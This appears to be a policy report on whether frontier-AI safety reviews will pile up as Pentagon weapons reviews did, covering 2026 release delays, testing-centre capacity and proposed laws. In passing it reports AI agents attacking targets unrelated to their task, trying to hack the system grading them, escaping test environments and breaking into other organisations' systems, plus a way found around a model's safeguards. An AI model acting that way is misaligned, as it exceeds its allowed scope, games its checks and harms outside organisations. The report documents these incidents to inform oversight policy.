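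Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, along with SecureBio and Accenture. But thezvi writes that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only part of the training process could miss a problem in the rest of it, and none of the three organisations has a stated power to stop a model.

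On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out further steps that Anthropic had taken and a plan for legislation. Together with earlier events, these steps make up a varied list of delays in 2026:

| Model | Delay | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Unavailable for 19 days from June | US government | Security |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Two-week staged release | OpenAI, with the US government | No published reason |
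| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Rollout halted in September | OpenAI | Risk of unauthorised behaviour |
| New Anthropic models | General release paused | Anthropic | Misuse filters were not good enough |
| An Anthropic frontier model | Full internal use delayed | Anthropic | More testing, monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic's next frontier model | Pretraining moved from November to January | Anthropic | Security and alignment |

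The last delay in the table involves the earliest kind of sign-off, since the model did not yet exist. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that pretraining will start at least six weeks late, and later still if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The Associated Press also describes the six weeks as a delay to pretraining, but Johnson applies them to a model's public release. Amodei did describe paused releases, but as a separate measure.

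Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to move dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Anthropic also now assesses whether significant new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training, which adds a sign-off for methods to those for models.

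Anthropic has also begun to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The most unusual of the November measures requires Anthropic to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then build even better ones. Employees may use the new model for work on security, alignment and safety as soon as Anthropic clears it for internal use. The company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

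Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as a 14-day wait. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8 per cent of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover between a third and a half. Research would slow by less than this, because the company could keep using its previous model during the wait.

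Besides the waiting period, his proposed law would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. The law would also make embedded evaluators compulsory.

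The law would also control how quickly developers advance. Amodei described two ways to do this. One would limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. The other, which he preferred, would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards had improved to match. He thought this would reward companies for making their technology safer. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules, so developers might still face separate state reviews.

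These are proposals from one company's chief executive, and they don't change what American developers must do now. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes the essay as a suggestion of what legislation might look like.

### The capacity of the American testing centre

CAISI would be an obvious place to put new federal reviews. It already has a role in the administration's private framework, and Amodei suggested that Congress could let it decide when a pause in training was justified.

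CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $200,000 per person-year, the rate assumed earlier for weapons paperwork, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Experienced AI researchers usually cost far more, so it could afford fewer. Its annual budget is about twice the estimated cost of writing one weapons programme's documents for a single milestone.

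The Associated Press calls the centre tiny and reports that staff have left. The administration hired a director for it in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told it to stop within days of the June order. Members of Congress asked for an explanation in August. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

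Control of the centre is also shifting. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a news report of 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while supporters hope that being closer to the President will bring it more money. If the three officials move to coordination work, the centre will have fewer people to test models unless it can replace them.

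### Which changes followed incidents

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the dates. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google reported on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

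The embedded evaluators are the clearest case of a check that followed an incident. Amodei's two reasons for his September plan were the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to improve AI. By his account, a swarm of agents (AI programs that act with little supervision) attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them.

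The White House accord was probably a response to the incidents too. Only eleven days after Google's disclosure, the signatories promised to prevent their models from hacking other systems, which closely matches the incidents. Concern about biological and chemical threats, however, is much older.

The June order and the export controls came before any of these disclosures. Google's model had already broken into three companies, but the public did not know. The Congressional Research Service connects both measures to what models could do in cyberspace. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns about it. Anthropic paused general releases after finding that its misuse filters were below the standard it wanted for more capable models.

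Amodei said no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay to pretraining. The 14-day wait is likewise mainly a response to a trend. METR had reported earlier in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

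## Whether the defence pattern would repeat in AI sign-off

AI sign-offs should grow as the Pentagon's reviews did if the same causes are at work. The table compares the causes as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Cause of growth in defence | Frontier AI | Compared with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules added after failures | Several checks followed the hacking incidents of 2026 | Stronger |
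| Reviewers take the blame for bad approvals but not for delay | True of officials, but a developer pays for its own delays | Reversed where the developer decides |
| Functional staff enforce their own subject | Few specialists can hold up a release | Weaker so far |
| The legislature demands detail | Congress, several states and the EU | Stronger |
| Staff rehearse briefings at each level | No count, but companies probably have fewer levels | Probably weaker |
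| Overloaded reviewers | Very few government testers | Stronger |
| Additions are easier than removals | Companies and presidents have dropped checks quickly | Partly reversed |
| New administrations revise the rules | Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day | Similar |

### Failures, legislatures and specialists

Failures have shaped AI rules more directly than they shaped the Pentagon's in the 1970s. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for new safety laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order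 an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

Unlike American weapons programmes, which answered to one legislature, frontier developers answer to several. *United States*, a summary of the requirements by the lawyer Tam, lists annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 and rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers in Connecticut, as well as the laws in California and New York. These laws mostly require documents, reports and audits, and do not make a release depend on a state's approval, so they are more likely to add paperwork and reviewers than approval gates.

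A federal law could combine the state requirements, but Congress may not pass one soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but that the 67 needed to override a presidential veto would be hard to find. Wiblin wants stronger regulation, so he has no reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

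AI does not yet have an equivalent of the Pentagon's large functional staffs. But the list of subjects to review is growing, and a bill introduced in November would have government reviewers look at radiological weapons too. Each subject needs different experts, and if each group of experts gets its own office with the power to object, reviews will probably grow much as the Pentagon's decision papers did.

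### Who pays for delay

A Pentagon reviewer had reason to ask for too much because he did not bear the losses from the delay he caused. A developer that reviews its own model has reason to ask for too little, since it bears those losses itself while most of the harm from the model falls on other people.

Suppose that one more test would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales and had a one in a thousand chance of preventing an attack that did $50 billion of damage. The test would prevent $50 million of damage on average, so it is worth running. But if the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, the test would save the company just $5 million on average, and skipping it would be more profitable. Company reviewers may therefore ask too few questions for the same reason that government reviewers ask too many, which is that neither group bears all the losses its decisions cause.

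Removing a check has also been easier in AI. Between September 2023 and November 2026, developers and governments adopted at least eight standing checks, six of them in 2026, and dropped or loosened three. None of the three cuts needed a legislature's consent. Pentagon officials could also have cut most of their own directives without asking Congress, so that alone does not explain the difference. A company has more reason than those officials did to cut its own safety policy, because the company bears the burden of following it. Once a check is in state or federal law, the developer can no longer remove it, and removal will probably become as hard as it was in defence.

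### Four reviews and a seven-week lead

Weapons take a decade or more to develop, while a frontier model can lose its lead within weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one capability index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times from February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

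Suppose four authorities each need 30 days with a model. If they work in parallel, the reviews take 30 days, well within the median lead. If they work one after another, the reviews take 120 days, almost two and a half times the median lead.

This comparison can mislead in two ways. A model can keep earning money long after it is no longer the best. And if every developer faces the same four reviews, the reviews delay all their releases and may hardly affect who leads.

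The delay matters more when some competitors are outside the scheme. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by four months at the closest. A 30-day delay to American releases would leave an average lead of about six months. A 120-day delay would cut the average lead to about three months, and would have eliminated the lead when it was smallest.

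Parallel review is also harder to arrange than the arithmetic suggests, because it finishes only when the slowest reviewer does. If each of the four reviewers has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four will is only 41 per cent. If one reviewer finds a fault, the developer may have to retrain the model, and the other three may then have to repeat their tests.

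In September the US administration asked to test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did, which could have made parallel reviews sequential. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Pentagon rarely reversed an added step within three weeks, but it is also hard for a developer to plan around a system that one office can change so quickly.

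The timing of a review matters as well as its length. A 30-day review before release delays each model, but the developer can start on the next one during the review, so the delays do not build up. A 30-day wait before internal use may hold up research that depends on the new model. If a developer lost the full 30 days each time, its fourth model would be about four months late. Pressure for early checks is growing because the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that risks now emerge during development. The institute says it does not want its recommendations to be compulsory but hopes they will inform formal standards.

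### The queue at a small testing centre

A shortage of reviewers can delay models even if nobody adds a gate. Suppose that a government team takes 30 days over each model and tests one at a time. If models arrive at random, the average wait before a test begins is

wait = S × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where S is the length of a review and u is the share of the time that the team is busy. With six models a year the team is busy half the time, and a model waits 15 days on average. With ten a year it is busy five-sixths of the time, and the wait rises to 75 days. The "30-day review" then takes 105.

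Suppose specialists add a few questions, so each review takes 33 days instead of 30. With ten models a year, the long-run average wait rises from 75 days to about 180. A small addition that would hardly matter to a well-staffed agency could therefore cause long delays at a centre as small as CAISSI.

### Tests that can run again and models that cannot come back

A computer can run many AI tests overnight and repeat them after every change to a model, which is impossible with a missile. Automation should make each test cheaper, but it may also lead reviewers to ask for more, since a specialist can say that another test costs almost nothing. If the cost of a test falls by 90% and reviewers ask for ten times as many, the developer saves nothing, and someone still has to interpret the results.

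Nuclear licensing suggests another limit. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes the licensing of the reactor company NuScale, which cost $500 million and involved 4,000 requests for further information. The paper attributes this burden to formal exchanges between the company and the regulator, and proposes that AI agents on each side handle them. That diagnosis favours the paper's own remedy, and some of the requests were probably about real gaps in the evidence. But the Pentagon's experience also suggests that much of the work is getting separate offices to agree, which faster tests would not change.

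A bigger difference is that a developer can switch off a model such as Fable 5, which it hosts on its own computers. Anthropic did so for 19 days in 2026. Officials can therefore correct a bad decision later, which lowers L in the formula for a gate's value, the loss that a review can still prevent. But they cannot undo an attack that has already happened, and a thief who copies the model can keep using it.

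A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. The case for a careful gate is therefore much stronger for open weights than for a hosted model of the same ability. But a gate on hosted models delays access to a capability for only a limited time if others publish weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That average is for general capability, and the gap for a particular dangerous capability, such as helping with a biological weapon, could be longer or shorter.

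### When competition wears a gate down

AI sign-offs could also fail by becoming too weak. Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause shows how competition can cause this. The pledge depends on Anthropic having a significant lead, so it restrains the company least when competitors are close.

The delays later in 2026 are evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic postponed training, and OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, although both had strong competitors. But these decisions came during a run of public incidents, when several developers were slowing down at once. The evidence would be stronger if a company accepted a long delay while a rival was pulling ahead.

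Gates can also require more paperwork while becoming less able to delay or stop a project. Under the White House accord, for example, a company could spend more on reports every year and still release every model on schedule. Something similar happened at the Pentagon in the early 2000s, when programmes prepared at length for reviews and usually passed them with immature technology. For AI, this outcome seems more likely than a long series of binding gates, because the present arrangements are mostly voluntary and few outsiders can stop a release.

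### The dispute over pre-approval

Castro argued against compulsory approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written in May 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He regards a model as closer to software or speech than to a drug, and American law mostly punishes harmful publication afterwards rather than licensing it in advance. He expects approval to turn technical decisions into political ones and to burden American firms while foreign and open-weight models remain available. He would instead give the government's testing centre more money for voluntary tests and fix the insecure software that makes cyber attacks easy.

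Castro's warning about delay fits the defence record, but his evidence is that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A statutory 30-day test would be much shorter, at least at first. His political argument is also weaker now, because the government suspended Fable 5 a few weeks later without an approval law. He is most persuasive on open weights, because an American approval requirement can't hold back a model that a foreign developer has already published.

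The Fable 5 case is central to the argument for compulsory review. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) reports that officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, in his view, but met a very different response. He argues that the government already has an informal veto, so the choice is whether to exercise it under known rules.

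Sexton accepts that an agency could be slow or political. He suggests time-limited, reversible decisions and a budget of at least $100 million a year for the testing centre. The government could instead license private auditors to do the work. That might limit political interference, but he admits that auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps.

His list of requirements would itself make reviews likely to multiply. Reviewers would ask whether a model is "safe to release", a question with no obvious limit, and consult the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and others. They would also keep reviewing it throughout development and after release. Each requirement is reasonable, but together they resemble the long list of advisers that the Pentagon had built up by 1980. Time limits would help only if they applied to all of these offices.

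*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building up the scheme in stages. Developers would first have to notify the government before a large training run. As risks rose, they would also need to provide a risk assessment, and eventually to get regulators' approval before the run. Safety testing would develop in the same way. Companies would start by sharing their test results, and later a "release gate" would let regulators decide whether a model could be released.

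Belfield's proposal adds duties by design, and there is a good argument for this, since officials can begin with a light duty and add expensive ones only when models become more dangerous. He would also raise the computing threshold over time, so that the rules continue to cover only a few models. But he gives no comparable steps for removing a duty from the models that remain covered. The Pentagon raised its spending thresholds too, which reduced the number of major programmes but did not shorten the review of each one.

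Independent audit avoids some of these problems because an auditor can examine a company's practices without holding up each model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes occasional deep assessments, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, which could happen within days or weeks. That would prevent reliance on outdated conclusions, but it could also create constant demand for new audits. The paper also warns that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

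### Would an AI regulator be more agile?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that an AI approval scheme would "necessarily" be more flexible and agile than earlier ones. Their own account of American rule-making gives good reason to doubt this. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review an important proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or 180 for a complex rule, and the final version may need another 90 days of review.

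At those limits the process takes between 210 and 360 days, not counting the agency's time drafting the rule and answering comments. The lead on Epoch AI's index would change four to seven times in that period if each leader lasted seven weeks. Mark and Scher acknowledge the mismatch and point out that Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and that agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause.

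*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the narrower claim that automated screening of research plans could be much faster than ethics boards or drug regulators. This is plausible for routine cases. But the paper concedes that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to, and the cases where this is hardest take reviewers longest.

Congress would therefore have to provide agility through exemptions, staff and money. Agility might not prevent requirements from piling up, because an agency that can drop a question in a week can also add one in a week. Slow rule-making somewhat restrains formal requirements, though it did not stop Pentagon staff from asking for things that no directive mentioned.

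### Limits that could prevent harmful growth

Fixed deadlines have the best record, based on evidence from drug approval, provided that reviewers have enough staff. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would go further than the drug law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

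Allowing release by default at the deadline gives the agency a strong reason to finish its reviews, but the reviews most likely to run out of time are those of the models that are hardest to judge. If the review team were as overloaded as the one in the queue example, many models would reach the public without a completed test. A developer could also hand over information late and wait for the deadline. A safer version would start the clock only when the developer has submitted all the required information, and would allow release by default only for hosted models, which the developer can withdraw. The bill also requires a new review after a "substantial modification". Unless the final rules define that phrase narrowly, a developer that updates its model often could spend much of the year under review.

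One accountable decision-maker could settle disputes between agencies and refuse questions that do not affect the decision, although NASA's record suggests that naming one person to decide does not keep the list of questions short. A single official is easier for a president or a large company to influence, and may miss what a dissenting specialist would have caught. A federal official also could not bind the British institute or the European Commission.

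A closed list of questions would address that more directly. It would also have prevented late objections like the one about Copperhead and bad weather. The obvious danger is that the list omits a hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the subject, so any list written now is likely to have gaps.

Short development cycles make this danger easier to manage for AI than it was for weapons. Officials could fix the list of questions when a review starts and revise it before the next model. A new question would then usually wait months, whereas at the Pentagon it might have waited years for the next milestone. Officials would still need an exception for urgent evidence of serious harm.

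American courts might enforce some of these limits. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing scheme for speech normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify a refusal. A Pentagon programme manager, by contrast, could not go to court to challenge a demand for an extra annex. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output counts as protected speech, and some neutral regulations do not need these safeguards.

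Expiry dates are useful only if it is clear what expires. An expiring approval adds work because the developer has to go through another review, whereas an expiring requirement reduces work unless somebody renews it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) includes such "sunset clauses" among its protections against abuse of a new government body's powers.

Suppose officials add two questions a year, and each question must be renewed every two years or dropped. If they renew half of those that come due, they remove a quarter of the list each year, and it levels off at eight questions. If they renew nine in ten, it levels off at 40. Expiry dates therefore do little to shorten the list if renewal is a formality, but a strict renewal rule may remove a useful question because the danger it covers is rare.

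Sharing evidence would be an easy way to cut duplication. A developer could run one agreed set of tests and send the results to every authority, each of which would then make its own decision. But every authority would miss whatever the tests missed. Two independent tests that each catch four faults in five would together miss one fault in 25, while two authorities reading the same results would miss one in five. It therefore makes sense to share routine tests and repeat the most important ones. Classified tests are harder to share, because many outside evaluators lack security clearances.

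Publishing counts is the easiest way to limit reviews. Nobody at the Pentagon could manage the total work that staff requests created, because nobody knew how much there was. An AI agency could publish the number of questions, the staff days each side spent, and the time from submission to decision. These figures would miss informal requests and would not measure the harm a review prevented. Officials might also merge several reviews to make the number look smaller. The agency should therefore also publish what each review changed.

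### Signs to watch for

Growth in reviews is harmful when the burden rises and safety does not improve. Several figures together could make a reasonable case that this is happening, though no single figure can show it.

| What to watch | Evidence of harmful accretion | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from submission to decision | Rises, although reviewers find no more faults | Stays level as officials add questions |
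| Repeated tests | Two authorities run the same routine test on an unchanged model | The second accepts the first one's results |
| Late questions | Reviewers could have asked them on the first day | They follow from new test results |
| Requirements | Officials add several a year and remove almost none | Officials drop questions that no longer find anything |
| Results of reviews | Almost no review changes a model, its safeguards or its release | A steady share lead to repairs, limits or delays |
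| Developers' review staff | Most of the growth is in writing and briefing | Most of the growth is in testing and repair |

Review results are the hardest of these to interpret, because developers, like weapons engineers, may fix problems before a review they expect. There will also be few reviews. If three of ten reviews lead to a change one year and one of ten does the next, the difference could easily be chance.

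Other signs would suggest that the gates are too weak. A developer might loosen a rule shortly before releasing a model that would have failed it, or officials might let most models through because the deadline had passed. Reviewers might record serious faults but approve the release without giving a reason.

Some evidence should arrive soon. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will show whether developers can reuse the documents they wrote for California. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is due to make recommendations early that year, which may replace existing checks or add to them. Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028.

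The comparison with defence would look right if, by the end of 2028, reviewers asked more questions about a typical frontier model than in 2026, took several months to decide and seldom prompted changes to the model. It would look wrong if they asked more questions but still decided within about 30 days, and could point to faults that developers had fixed because of the reviews. Outsiders cannot currently tell which is happening, because the federal framework is secret and CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments. Developers could publish how long they wait for decisions on their models and how many people prepare the models for review, without revealing anything about the tests.
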